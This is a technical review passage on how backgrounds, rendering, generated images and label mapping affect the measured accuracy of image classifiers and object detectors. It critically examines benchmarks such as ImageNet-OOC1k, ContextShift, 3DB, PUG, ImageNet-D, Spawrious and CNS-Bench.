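Classifiers seem to need sky to recognise an airplane. Among the first half of the classifiers, accuracy on airplanes was about 5 points lower on sky or clouds than on plain grey, and 27 to 51 points lower on each of the other six backgrounds, with buildings the worst. Rarity doesn't explain which combinations of object and background are hard. Trucks are seldom at sea, but more than a third of COCO's airplane photographs contain a building. That building may be a distant terminal, though, whereas Li's crops fill the whole frame with building.

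A building in the background may also push a classifier towards a road vehicle, since buildings appear in 61% of COCO's car photographs, 69% of its bus photographs and 58% of its truck photographs. One test would be to count how many of the misclassified airplanes on building backgrounds are labelled as cars, buses or trucks.

The scoring may also contribute. The eight labels cover 147 ImageNet classes, of which 118 are dogs. Airplane, horse and train have one class each. A classifier that spreads its probability thinly over all these classes will predict "dog". This could explain why no background changed accuracy on dogs by more than about two points, and why average accuracy was only about 50% with eight possible answers. It could also make airplanes look more dependent on their background than they would if every label had the same number of classes.

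Li's comparison with grey shows that almost any real background lowers accuracy. Averaged over the 64 combinations, the loss was about 11 points for the first half of the classifiers, and no background reliably raised accuracy. Even sky behind an airplane was worse than grey. Texture or clutter behind an object probably makes it harder to recognise, whatever the background depicts. In a benchmark that compared unusual backgrounds only with grey, this general loss would look like an effect of the wrong setting. Li's random pairings avoid this error.

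### Accuracy falls as the object moves further from the scene's original class

Li's eight backgrounds have no natural order from suitable to unsuitable. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built a larger benchmark, ImageNet-OOC1k, that orders backgrounds this way. They made the backgrounds by erasing the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and inpainting the holes. A person selected each region to erase and repeated the inpainting if the result looked wrong, because automatic inpainting often left repeated textures or traces of the object. They also cut out 12,321 objects from 918 classes. For the main experiment, they pasted up to four objects of each class onto 260 of the backgrounds, producing 953,862 composites.

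Their measure of distance compares the class of the pasted object with the class of the object that used to be in the scene. The last layer of an ImageNet classifier has a list of weights u_i for each class i, and classes that look alike tend to have similar weights. The distance between classes i and j is

d(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖).

Bersch and colleagues put this distance on a common scale across ten classifiers, averaged it, and ranked the classes by their average distance from each background's original class. For a background that originally contained a hen, for example, other birds rank as close to the hen class.

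All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew, including CLIP, the only vision-language model. Depending on the model, top-1 accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the 25 closest ranks and the 25 furthest.

They also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Accuracy on objects against black, white or random-noise backgrounds was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs. On backgrounds with the object erased, six representative models predicted the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. When a model was wrong, its prediction was among the 25 classes closest to the correct one about a quarter of the time, nearly nine times as often as by chance.

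Scenery evidently narrows down what an object might be, though traces of the erased object could contribute to the 13.3%. They could also affect the distance curve, since a faint remaining outline of the hen might help a model recognise a pasted duck but not a pasted television. The people checking the inpainting will have caught obvious traces, but a network may respond to ones that people can't see.

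Differences in the pasted objects explain part of the decline. Averaged over all 35 models, accuracy fell by 14.5 points from the closest ranks to the furthest. After Bersch and colleagues adjusted for the objects' position and size and for how hard each background and cut-out was in general, the fall was 9.9 points, about a third smaller. Most of that reduction came from adjusting for the individual cut-outs, while position and size made little difference.

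Accuracy fell with distance on most backgrounds but rose on a minority. Most of the falls were on nature scenes, while rises were more likely on scenes of homes, streets and other human surroundings. So although the average decline is reliable, it doesn't predict how accuracy will change on a particular background.

Bersch and colleagues also looked inside ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that divides a picture into small patches and combines information from them into one answer. Most of the extra errors at greater distances were on pictures where few patches supported the correct class. In another group of errors, many patches supported the correct class but the final answer was still wrong, although the correct class was among the model's top five answers in 98.7% of these cases. A rule that used the patches to choose between the model's top two answers raised accuracy by 5.7 points, but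 the researchers chose its settings on the same images, so the gain on new images may be smaller.

### Object detectors return fewer boxes

An object detector draws and labels a box around each object it finds, so it can return nothing, whereas a classifier has to give an answer for every picture. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors on objects from COCO pasted onto photographs of places, such as kitchens and gardens, that contained no detectable objects of their own.

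For photographs with a single object, new backgrounds increased the number of missed objects by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. At 227%, a detector that had missed 10 objects in 100 would miss about 33. The total number of boxes fell by 31% to 44%, and false detections fell by 33% to 61%. This suggests that the detectors mostly failed to detect the pasted objects rather than mislabeling them, since mislabeling should have increased false detections.

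False detections fell partly because the experiment's new backgrounds contained nothing that a detector would readily mistake for an object. Zlotnikov and colleagues provide better evidence by checking whether a detector had produced any box that roughly matched the object, even at very low confidence. On the least compatible fifth of backgrounds, the share of objects with such a box was 22.5% lower than in the original pictures. When both pictures had a matching box, its confidence was only 3.3% lower on the new background. The main problem was therefore that detectors produced no suitable box, and lowering the confidence threshold would recover only some of the missed objects. Similarly, most of ViT-B/16's extra errors were on pictures with little evidence for the object in any patch.

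They measured compatibility by how often an object and a type of place appear together. For object o and place p, the score is

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) P(p))] / (−log₂ P(o, p))

where P(o, p) is the share of all images that show the object in that type of place. The abbreviation stands for normalised pointwise mutual information. The score is 0 if the object and place appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always appear together. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

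Detectors did best on moderately compatible backgrounds. When backgrounds were split into fifths from least to most compatible, the share of objects with a matching box fell by 22.5%, 7.3%, 3.6%, 5.9% and 9.9%, respectively. The pattern was weaker in unedited COCO photographs. Compared with the middle fifth, detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least compatible fifth and 8% to 23% more in the most compatible fifth.

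### Why one curve falls steadily and the other has a peak

The two benchmarks order backgrounds differently. ImageNet-OOC1k takes its distances from classifiers, so they reflect which classes classifiers treat as similar. If a scene suggests its original class and others like it, a pasted object from a very different class should be hardest to classify. When Bersch and colleagues used distances based on a dictionary's hierarchy of words or on CLIP's text vectors, the curves had a different shape. Distances from independently trained image models, fitted to ImageNet's classes, reproduced the steady decline. The steady decline therefore depends on measuring distance by visual similarity between classes.

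NPMI measures something else. Cups often appear in kitchens but don't look like them. It also has a property that could produce the peak by itself. Suppose an object appears in half of all images and a type of place accounts for one image in 365. Even if every picture of that place contains the object, the score is only

log₂(2) / log₂(365) ≈ 0.12.

Very common objects, such as people, can't have high compatibility scores with any of these places, while rarer objects can, so the most compatible fifth of backgrounds will contain fewer common objects than the middle fifth. If common objects are easier to detect, overall accuracy will peak in the middle even if it doesn't peak there for any single class.

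This explanation would apply to the unedited photographs too, so finding the same pattern there doesn't rule it out. Zlotnikov and colleagues also ordered the backgrounds by how often the object and place appear together, without adjusting for how common each one is. Accuracy then rose steeply and levelled off, with no fall at the high end, as we would expect if the adjustment caused the fall. Plotting a separate curve for each class would settle the question.

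Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest instead that detectors learn what an object normally looks like in a familiar place, including its size, position and lighting. A bus pasted into a bus station at the wrong size breaks this pattern, but detectors have no such detailed pattern for buses in less familiar places. This explanation is plausible. The effect would be smaller in ImageNet-OOC1k because objects there have random positions and sizes at every distance, so any resulting loss would be spread over the whole curve.

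The difference in task probably matters too. A classifier has to give one label to a whole picture of a duck in a kitchen, so the kitchen objects compete with the duck for that label, whereas a detector can find the duck without labeling the kitchen.

### Which distortions can affect a comparison?

Pasting doesn't necessarily bias a comparison between two backgrounds. Let a(y, c) again be a model's accuracy on class y in context c, here in real photographs, and let p(y, c) be the accuracy lost to pasting. The difference between two backgrounds in a set of composites is

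[a(y, c₁) − a(y, c₂)] − [p(y, c₁) − p(y, c₂)].

The second bracket is zero if pasting reduces performance equally on both backgrounds, but not if a distortion depends on the background. For example, a missing shadow is more conspicuous on snow than in long grass, and an airplane photographed in bright sunlight fits a sunny sky better than a shaded wall.

The three benchmarks control some distortions better than others:

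| Distortion | What the researchers did | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Visible edges | Li trimmed and blurred the masks; Bersch and colleagues measured the contrast across edges; Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five blending settings | Subtler differences in texture or sharpness |
| Mismatched light | Zlotnikov and colleagues adjusted an object's brightness by up to 15% to match the background | Light from the wrong direction or of the wrong colour |
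| Size in the picture | Li fixed it; Bersch and colleagues varied it at random and adjusted for the rest | A size that makes no sense in the scene |
| Missing shadows | No separate test | Objects that appear to float |
| Impossible scenes | Zlotnikov and colleagues also tested unedited photographs | Other differences between those photographs |

Edge artifacts from pasting do not seem to explain the overall pattern of results. When Bersch and colleagues accounted for contrast across object edges, the estimated decline hardly changed, from 0.585 to 0.583 points per 100 ranks. The curves in ContextShift kept their general shape under every setting, from plain cutting and pasting to heavy smoothing, though the size of the loss varied.

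Object size needs careful control because it can matter more than the background. When Zlotnikov and colleagues shrank objects within their original photographs and inpainted the gaps, the number of missed objects rose by 106% on average across five detectors.

They also moved objects to another position in the same photograph. This tests the effect of pasting more strictly than putting an object back where it was, because any rim around the object now lies against different pixels and the shadow no longer lines up with it. The number of missed objects rose by 16% on average, compared with 46% when they pasted objects onto new backgrounds and scored them in a similar way. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different selections of photographs and moving an object changes its position as well as pasting it, but it suggests that pasting accounts for a minority of the objects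 missed on new backgrounds.

A similar experiment could measure the effect of shadows. A benchmark builder could erase an object's shadow from its original photograph, change nothing else, and measure how much accuracy falls. Repeating this on snow, grass and roads would show whether the loss depends on the surface. If it does, missing shadows would bias comparisons between backgrounds.

Impossible scenes are harder to deal with because better image editing can't fix them. Trucks don't drive on the open sea, so a model that treats the sea as evidence against a truck will usually be right. A low score on such pictures shows that the model uses the background, but not that it will make many mistakes in practice. Photographs of real scenes, such as CounterAnimal's, are a better guide to how often it will make them.

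## What can rendered and generated test images control, and are they realistic enough?

A pasted cow keeps the light of the meadow it came from. Rendering avoids this problem because a program computes the object and its surroundings together. The program starts from a 3D model of the object, which consists of a mesh (a list of points joined into small triangles) and a description of the surface's colour, roughness and shine. Other numbers give the object's position, rotation and size, the camera's position and field of view, and the direction and brightness of the lights. From these the program works out the colour of every pixel:

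image = R(object, pose, scene, camera, lights)

Changing one of these inputs and rendering again produces a second picture that differs from the first only in that factor and its effects, such as a longer shadow. The builder also knows what the object is without an annotator, although something else in the scene may hide it.

### Mugs, elephants and 3D models of uneven quality

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) describes software that does this with Blender, a free 3D graphics program. A user supplies 3D models and surroundings and lists the factors to vary. The software renders the combinations and records how a vision model classifies each one. The researchers tested ResNet-18 on objects from 16 ImageNet classes. This model scores 69.8% on ImageNet's validation images.

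Their backgrounds were panoramic images that also lit the object, so a mug in a field received the field's light. This makes the pictures more believable than composites, but background and lighting changed together. Average accuracy on a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. For one mug rendered in 408 surroundings, accuracy was highest among fields, mountains and open skies, and lowest indoors and in cities, where mugs are more common. Backgrounds with more edges generally gave lower accuracy. Similarly, almost any real background in Li's composites gave worse results than plain grey. Clutter can evidently affect accuracy more than whether the place suits the object.

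Rendering also lets researchers test a hunch quickly. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that accuracy fell when the camera could see into the mug, and that mugs in ImageNet's photographs usually contain coffee. In an experiment that took one researcher less than a day, they filled the 3D mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee and changed nothing else. The model gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of viewpoints, and it was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee.

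*PUG* (2023) describes larger sets that researchers at Meta made with Unreal Engine, a video game engine. The same kind of software produced the synthetic half of Common-O Bench. One set, PUG: Animals, contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four surface textures and four camera angles, or 215,040 images. In ObjectNet, by contrast, at least 70% of the possible combinations have no image. Rendering PUG: Animals took about an hour on 64 graphics processors. The same elephant appears on a road and in a museum, so the set swaps context without any pasting. But all 3,072 elephant pictures show that one elephant, so they are weak evidence of how a model would handle others.

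PUG: ImageNet covers more objects, with 724 3D models from 151 ImageNet classes. It varies one factor at a time, which took 122 images per model. Combining all 64 backgrounds, seven sizes, nine textures, 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations and seven light levels would have taken about 9.1 million per model. Because only one factor changes at a time, the set can't show how factors interact. In 3DB's tests, for example, ResNet-18 was generally good at recognising an orange at double size, but failed at that size on one brightly lit mountain background.

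The table gives top-1 accuracy for four of the 11 models tested on PUG: ImageNet, as percentages:

| Model | ImageNet photographs | Size varied | Background varied | Light varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 35.7 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 52.9 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-Large | 85.8 | 46.4 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

ResNet-50 scores 52 points lower with varied backgrounds than on ImageNet, but backgrounds don't explain the whole gap, because its score is low whichever factor varies. Much of the gap may come from the 3D models. Many came from Sketchfab, an online library, and according to the dataset's documentation, their quality varies significantly and nobody removed views in which something hides the object. Comparing factors within the set avoids most of this problem. Varying the background gave scores 6 to 18 points lower than varying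 the size, though that difference also depends on how extreme the chosen sizes and backgrounds were. The very low scores for lighting could mean that vision models perform badly in dim or harsh light, or that some light levels make the object nearly invisible. Testing whether people can recognize the objects in the same images would settle which explanation is right.

Leclerc and colleagues checked their 3D models by rendering each one in an easy pose on a plain white background. ResNet-18 recognised the banana in 96.8% of these pictures but the bowl in only 17.5%, although it recognised 84% of the bowls in ImageNet's photographs. If it then scored badly on that bowl in a kitchen, we could conclude little about the effect of the kitchen. With only one 3D model for a class, we also can't tell whether bowls in general render badly or this bowl is unusual.

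### Recreating the failures in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues also tested whether ResNet-18's failures on renders recur in photographs. They furnished a studio, built a 3D copy of it, and gathered real objects that they had 3D models of or could scan. They rendered each object in many positions and rotations, then picked five renders that ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it misclassified. They recreated each scene in the studio using a phone app that laid the render over the camera's view, much as ObjectNet's app did with its box.

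The model's result on the photograph (right or wrong) matched its result on the render 85% of the time. Half of the chosen renders were failures, so if renders told us nothing about photographs, the two would have matched 50% of the time, however easy the photographs were. Put another way, the model was 70 percentage points more likely to be right about a photograph if it had been right about the matching render:

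P(photo right | render right) − P(photo right | render wrong) = 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70

This is strong evidence that failures caused by pose and position carry over to real photos, at least for this classifier. It doesn't cover backgrounds, because every scene was in the same room. The match was also worse for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill. Scanners record reflections as part of an object's colour. The researchers had already adjusted the 3D models' surfaces by hand to make them look more real. A builder who downloads thousands of models can't do that for each one, so 85% may be optimistic for a large rendered test set.

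### Changing only the camera's distance

Earlier experiments that cropped ObjectNet's photographs couldn't separate the effect of an object's size in the frame from the effects of clutter and lost detail. *Beyond Resolution* (Meivar, Kedem and colleagues, 2026) used renders to separate them. The researchers took 3,021 objects from Objaverse, a large collection of 3D models, scaled them to the same overall size, and rendered each at five camera distances, for 15,105 images. The viewpoint, lights and plain grey background stayed the same.

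The task was instance retrieval, in which a model has to find another picture of the same object in a large collection, so the results don't translate directly into classification accuracy. All 12 models did much worse when the two pictures showed the object from different distances. When one distance was 3.3 times the other, even the best model ranked the right object first only 12.6% of the time.

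A distant object covers fewer pixels and also fills less of the frame. To separate the two effects, Meivar and colleagues cropped both pictures to the object and enlarged the crops to the same size. This made the object fill both frames but did not restore the lost detail, so the failures that remained were attributed to lost detail. For DINOv3-L, a model trained on images without labels, cropping reduced the failure rate from 21.5% to 4.0%, which means lost detail accounted for 19% of the original failures and framing for the rest. Framing accounted for at least 80% of failures in nine of the 12 models. The exceptions were two vision-language models and one model built for 3D reconstruction.

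They then removed the difference in detail by pasting the same object pixels onto larger and larger grey canvases. The similarity between DINOv3-L's representations of the same object fell to as low as 0.77, where 1 means identical. So the share of the frame that an object fills can change a model's output even without clutter or blur. This effect could well explain some of the improvement from cropping ObjectNet's photographs.

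The finding was also useful on real photographs. Meivar and colleagues searched the 100 million images in the ILIAS benchmark with several resized copies of each query picture, then re-ranked the results using crops of the objects in them. This gave the best accuracy reported on ILIAS. Photographing the same objects would be more direct evidence, but a fix based on a quirk of the renders would probably not have helped on real photographs.

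### Why a request for a cow on a beach may not produce one

Rendering requires a 3D model of every object, whereas a generative model needs only a description. Most generated test sets use a diffusion model. Its developers add random noise to a huge number of captioned images and train a network to predict the noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, using the user's request as the caption. To edit a photograph, it can add noise to all or part of the image and then remove it using a new request.

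The request steers this process but doesn't guarantee the result. At each step the network makes the picture more like training images with similar captions, and nothing checks that the requested object is there. If very few training captions mentioned frogs in falling snow, the picture may contain snow and no frog, or an animal that only roughly resembles a frog.

The generator also draws a new object for each request. "A cow on grass" and "a cow on a beach" produce two different cows, and the generator may tend to draw beach cows smaller or less like cows. A builder can still generate equal numbers of images for every combination of object and background, but a drop in accuracy between grass and beach could come from differences between the cows rather than from the background.

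Researchers can keep the object fixed by generating only the background. *Consistency Beyond Contrast* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that when a generator repainted the area around an object, it often blurred the object's edges and left a background still influenced by the object. The researchers instead generated complete scenes, such as skies and natural landscapes, and pasted cut-outs of the original objects onto them. Existing detectors did notably worse on a test set altered in this way, while the performance of the researchers' own detector hardly changed. But their detector had been trained on similar composites, so it may have learned to handle pasted objects as well as new backgrounds.

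### ImageNet-D keeps the pictures that four models get wrong

For *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated pictures of the 113 classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. They paired every class with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.8% of the pictures with varied backgrounds, compared with 74.6% of ImageNet's photographs and 66.9% of ObjectNet's. Unusual backgrounds alone evidently didn't make generated objects hard for this model to classify.

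Zhang and colleagues then kept only the images that four models all misclassified. Three of the four were versions of CLIP, including ViT-L/14, so at most 4.2% of the images with varied backgrounds can have been kept. After people checked the labels, 4,835 images remained. ResNet-101 scored 12.6% on these, compared with 67.7% on ImageNet. A CLIP model that was not used in the selection scored 21.9%, compared with 68.0% on ImageNet.

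Most of this drop comes from the selection. When the researchers selected ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same way, the same CLIP model scored 11.1% on them. They present this as evidence that generated pictures can expose shared failures about as well as photographs can. That is reasonable, but it also means ImageNet-D's low scores don't measure how much unusual backgrounds, textures or materials lower accuracy.

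The scores of models that answer in words are not directly comparable with ResNet-101's 12.6%. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA only had to choose between the correct label and the wrong label that CLIP ViT-L/14 had rated most likely, so guessing would have scored 50%. MiniGPT-4 scored 72.0%, while LLaVA scored 49.7%, no better than chance.

Keeping only failures also concentrates label errors. Suppose 1% of the pictures with varied backgrounds don't show the requested object, and CLIP gives some other answer for all of them. They would make up about a quarter of CLIP's errors, because it got only 4.2% wrong in total, so the human check is essential. Ten online workers judged each picture in a sample, and the researchers discarded responses from anyone who failed hidden test questions. The remaining workers reached 91.09% agreement.

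If that means workers accepted the label in about 91% of judgements, the other 9% matter little for ResNet-101, which was wrong on 87% of the images, but could matter a good deal for MiniGPT-4, which was wrong on 28%. The check was also fairly lenient, because workers saw the object's name before judging whether they could recognise it, and they could also accept something that wasn't the object but could be used as one.

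### Spawrious and the generator's own habits

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) uses generated images for both training and testing. It contains 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds, such as beach, jungle and snow. In one version, 97% or 87% of a breed's training pictures share a background that no other breed has, and all its test pictures show a different one. In a harder version, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share another two, and the pairs swap backgrounds for the test.

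Every training method tested scored 98% to 99% on new images with the same backgrounds as in training. When the backgrounds were swapped, an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 scored between 53.1% and 83.8%, depending on the version of the test. The best of five special training methods scored 68.9% on the version the researchers call hardest.

The generator sometimes didn't follow part of a request, so Lynch and colleagues ran a captioning program on every picture and kept those whose captions contained important words, such as "dog". This check can confirm that a picture shows a dog, but not that the dog is a corgi. The high scores on familiar backgrounds are evidence that the breeds at least looked consistently different. Where two breeds share their backgrounds, a model can't use the background to tell them apart, so it could reach 98% only by recognizing differences between the dogs.

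This doesn't rule out that the generator draws corgis differently in the snow. The errors suggest that the background itself matters, though. Dachshunds on snow, for instance, were most often misclassified as Labradors, the breed that had appeared on snow in training. Training a classifier on every breed against every background would be a more direct check. If it did equally well everywhere, the dogs must be recognisable in all six settings.

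Spawrious is also an unreliable way to tell which training method is best. The method with the highest average score on ResNet-18 was nearly tied for last on ResNet-50. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark of this kind can do poorly on another. They advise choosing a method based on its results on the benchmark most similar to the intended use.

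### Adding snow by degrees

The test sets above treat a background as either present or absent, but snow on a street can be light or heavy. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) gradually increases the strength of 14 changes, including six kinds of weather, such as snow and fog, and eight styles, such as cartoon and painting. The weather changes alter the background but can also cover the object, so they don't test context alone.

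The method adds a small set of adjustments, called a LoRA adapter, to the numbers that make up the generator. If θ stands for the generator's original numbers, the adjusted generator uses

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

where s sets the strength. The researchers trained an adapter for each combination of class and change, 1,400 in all, to capture the difference between, say, "fox" and "fox in heavy snow". They then generated each picture six times from the same starting noise, raising s from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The adapter was switched off for the first quarter of the steps, when the layout of a picture takes shape, so the fox stayed roughly where it was while the snow built up. The increase isn't perfectly smooth. An automatic measure of how well a picture matched the requested change rose in only 73% of the steps.

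A strong adapter can also destroy the object in a picture. To detect this, Dünkel and colleagues built a filter from four automatic checks. Two compare the picture with text naming the class, and two compare it with the unaltered version. The filter rejects any picture that fails at least two checks. On pictures labelled by people, it caught 88% of those that no longer showed their class and wrongly rejected 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only CLIP's match between picture and text caught 90% but wrongly rejected 36%, many of which were just hard to classify.

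Of 420,000 generated pictures, 192,168 remained. People checked 300 of these and found three that no longer showed the class. That is an error rate of 1%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 3%.

The researchers tested more than 40 classifiers. ResNet-50's average accuracy fell from 91% on unaltered pictures to 72% at the highest strength. ViT-B/16 lost 18 points, while DeiT3-B, a similar network with a more modern training procedure, lost 12. Testing at several strengths revealed differences that a single strength would have missed. With a light painting style, ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy than the other kinds of network in the comparison, but with a strong one it lost more. Failures rose steadily with snow but jumped at a strength of 1.5 with the cartoon style, perhaps because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class.

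The large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 lost only 5 or 6 points at the highest strength. This may understate the drop, because the filter uses CLIP and DINOv2 to decide which pictures have changed too much, so it may remove some that these models would have got wrong.

### Do results on generated pictures hold for photographs?

Dünkel and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs, then tested it on their generated pictures and on OOD-CV's bad-weather photographs. Accuracy on the generated pictures stayed around 95% up to a strength of 1.5 and then declined, but it remained above the accuracy on the real bad-weather photographs, which was 70.3% for snow, 66.2% for rain and 62.5% for fog. The fog score comes from only 24 photographs, so its standard error is about 10 points.

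They attribute the difference to other problems in the photographs, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. That is plausible, but generated objects may also be easier to recognise, as they were for CLIP before ImageNet-D's selection.

Overlapping training data could make generated images easier for models such as CLIP. Stable Diffusion, which produced the pictures in ImageNet-D, Spawrious and CNS-Bench, was trained on captioned web images, as was CLIP. Some open versions of CLIP were trained on LAION, the same family of datasets that Stable Diffusion used. *PUG* points out that a generator can also reproduce pictures from its training data. Stable Diffusion also processes prompts with a CLIP-type text model, so its typical backpack may be close to that of the model under test. Alternatively, the generated images may be easier just because their objects are large and central.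 Testing a classifier trained only on ImageNet on ImageNet-D's unselected pictures would help separate these explanations, and searching the generator's training images for near copies would test directly for reproduction.

A network can also easily tell generated pictures from photographs, even when the generated ones look convincing to people. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reports an experiment with 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears. The researchers had a vision-language model describe each photograph, then generated matching pictures from the descriptions. A classifier separated the real pictures from the generated ones with very high confidence. Among models trained only on generated pictures, however, error on generated test pictures at least roughly indicated error on real ones. Generated tests can therefore be useful despite detectable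 differences, but this result may not extend to models trained on photographs, which are the ones most people want to test.

Further training also hints at how realistic generated pictures are. When Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on generated pictures that the selecting models had classified correctly, its accuracy rose by 19.3 points on ImageNet-D but by only 4.6 on ObjectNet's photographs. Training on an equal number of extra ImageNet photographs raised the ObjectNet score by 3.3 points. Much of what the network learned from the generated pictures therefore seems to have been specific to such pictures. Training on CNS-Bench's pictures transferred better, raising ResNet-50's accuracy on the artwork in ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, though it lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2 points. Because ImageNet-R tests artwork, this is better evidence for the realism of CNS-Bench's generated styles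 than for that of its snow or fog.

A closer equivalent of 3DB's studio test would be to recreate generated scenes with real objects and photograph them, using half that a model had classified correctly and half that it had misclassified. This would be practical for a scene such as a teapot in a bathtub, and would show whether the model's failures come from the scene itself or from how the generator depicted it.

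## What limits the number of classes and images in a controlled test set?

ObjectNet has 313 classes with about 160 photographs of each, while PUG: Animals has 70 classes with 3,072 renders of each. The sizes differ because of how the images were made. ObjectNet's workers could photograph only objects that they owned and could safely move, and each attempt took time. A renderer produces another picture in about a second, but only of objects that somebody has already modelled in 3D.

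### Choosing the classes

Barbu and colleagues began with a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55 that people couldn't easily move (such as beds), that were unsafe to handle (fire alarms), that workers disagreed about (armbands), that raised privacy concerns (people) or that were alive (plants). They dropped another 52, such as golf clubs, because they were too rare, which left 313.

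The counts they give for the first five reasons add up to only 41, although 55 classes were dropped. They explain the mismatch by saying that some classes had several reasons against them, but that would push the total above 55. At least 14 of the dropped classes therefore have no stated reason.

These exclusions leave ObjectNet without animals. Composites and generated images avoid this restriction. ImageNet-OOC1k, for example, covers 918 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, because building it required only a photograph and a mask of each object.

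Builders may also choose classes that they expect a shift to affect. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this for *GeoDE*, a set of photographs that paid workers took in six regions of the world. They wanted objects that look different from region to region, so they searched the tags of an existing web collection for suitable ones. In one of their three tests, they trained a classifier on every region but one and kept a tag if the classifier did much worse on the missing region. They then removed wild animals and things that aren't objects, and merged variants such as temples, churches and mosques into "religious building". The final list has 40 classes.

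Choosing objects this way is sensible for finding regional differences, but it makes them look larger than they are for ordinary objects. CLIP scored 85.8% on GeoDE's European photographs and 78.7% on its African ones. The gap would probably be smaller for 40 household objects drawn at random. NOOCh has a similar bias because its 12 tasks are those where unusual context hurt a model most.

### Matching one list of labels to another

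A classifier trained on ImageNet can predict only ImageNet's classes, so a benchmark builder has to match the new labels to them. Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes have a match. These contain 18,574 photographs, or 37% of the dataset, and the builder can't test an ImageNet classifier on the rest. The builder can test a vision-language model on all 313 classes because it needs only their names.

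To match GeoDE classes to ImageNet, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked up each class in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy, and accepted the matching concept and everything below it. Two classes, "backyard" and "toothpaste/toothpowder", had no match in ImageNet. Matching the Dollar Street photographs, which show everyday items in 404 homes in 63 countries, took more manual work. In *The Dollar Street Dataset*, Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues used a program to find similar names, then corrected the results by hand, matching 96 of 289 topics to ImageNet classes. After they dropped topics with fewer than 50 images, 21,536 of the 38,479 photographs remained.

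How much of a test set can be used depends on the label list the models were trained on. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) tested detectors trained on COCO's 80 categories, using the 29 it matched to ObjectNet. These correspond to 35 ObjectNet classes because some COCO categories cover several, as "bottle" does for bottles of water, cooking oil, beer and wine. This left 5,875 photographs. The overlap could have been larger, since fork, spoon, scissors, skateboard, handbag, toothbrush and wine glass appear under the same names in both lists but not in Borji's mapping. The mapping also pairs COCO's "suitcase" with ObjectNet's briefcases, although ObjectNet has a separate suitcase class.

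Both detectors did much worse on ObjectNet. For EfficientDet, average precision on large objects fell from 64.8 on COCO to 24.7. Nearly all the ObjectNet objects count as large by COCO's definition, so this comparison is fairer than one across all sizes. But each ObjectNet photograph has only one labelled box. If a picture of a banana also shows a chair, the usual scoring treats a correct box around the chair as a false detection. Borji also tried to put neighbouring objects of the same class into a single box, so a detector that boxed each chair separately would lose credit. We can't tell how much of the 40-point loss comes from these labelling choices.

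Even labels with the same name may mean different things in two datasets. Dollar Street's tags describe what a thing is for, so a photograph of a hand may be tagged "toothbrush" if the family cleans its teeth by hand. Such tags would lower accuracy most in the poorest homes, where ImageNet classifiers did in fact do worst. The correct label was among their top five answers for 18.0% of images from the poorest quarter of homes and 57.4% of images from the richest quarter. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues don't report how many images have such tags.

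Classes can also overlap within one list. GeoDE has both "dustbin" and "waste container", the first meant for indoor objects and the second for outdoor ones. CLIP scored 37.3% on dustbins, its lowest score for any class. If CLIP often classified dustbins as waste containers, the overlap partly explains the low score. Merging the two classes and rescoring the predictions would show whether this happened, without new photographs.

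The builder must also decide which answers a model may give. Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph of a computer mouse a 40% probability of being a desk and a 35% probability of being a computer mouse. Its answer is wrong if all 1,000 ImageNet classes are allowed, but right if only the 113 classes shared with ObjectNet are allowed, because ObjectNet has no desk class. Two researchers can therefore correctly report different scores for the same model on the same photographs.

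### How the answer format changes the score

Multimodal language models take pictures and text as input and answer in words, so the tester has even more choices to make. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues measured the effect of several of these choices on ImageNet photographs. They gave GPT-4o 625 images, one per class, with four possible answers for each. It scored 99.6% against ImageNet's original labels when the three wrong answers were random classes, and 90.7% when they were classes that another classifier, EVA-02, tends to confuse with the right one. With all 1,000 class names in the prompt, it scored 74.7%.

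The pictures and the original labels were the same in each test, so the 25-point difference comes from the format. Random wrong answers make the task easy because a model only has to tell a teapot from, for example, a beagle, a lorry and a volcano. They also make the effect of a distribution shift hard to detect, because a model that confuses teapots with coffee pots when the background is unusual will still choose "teapot" from that list.

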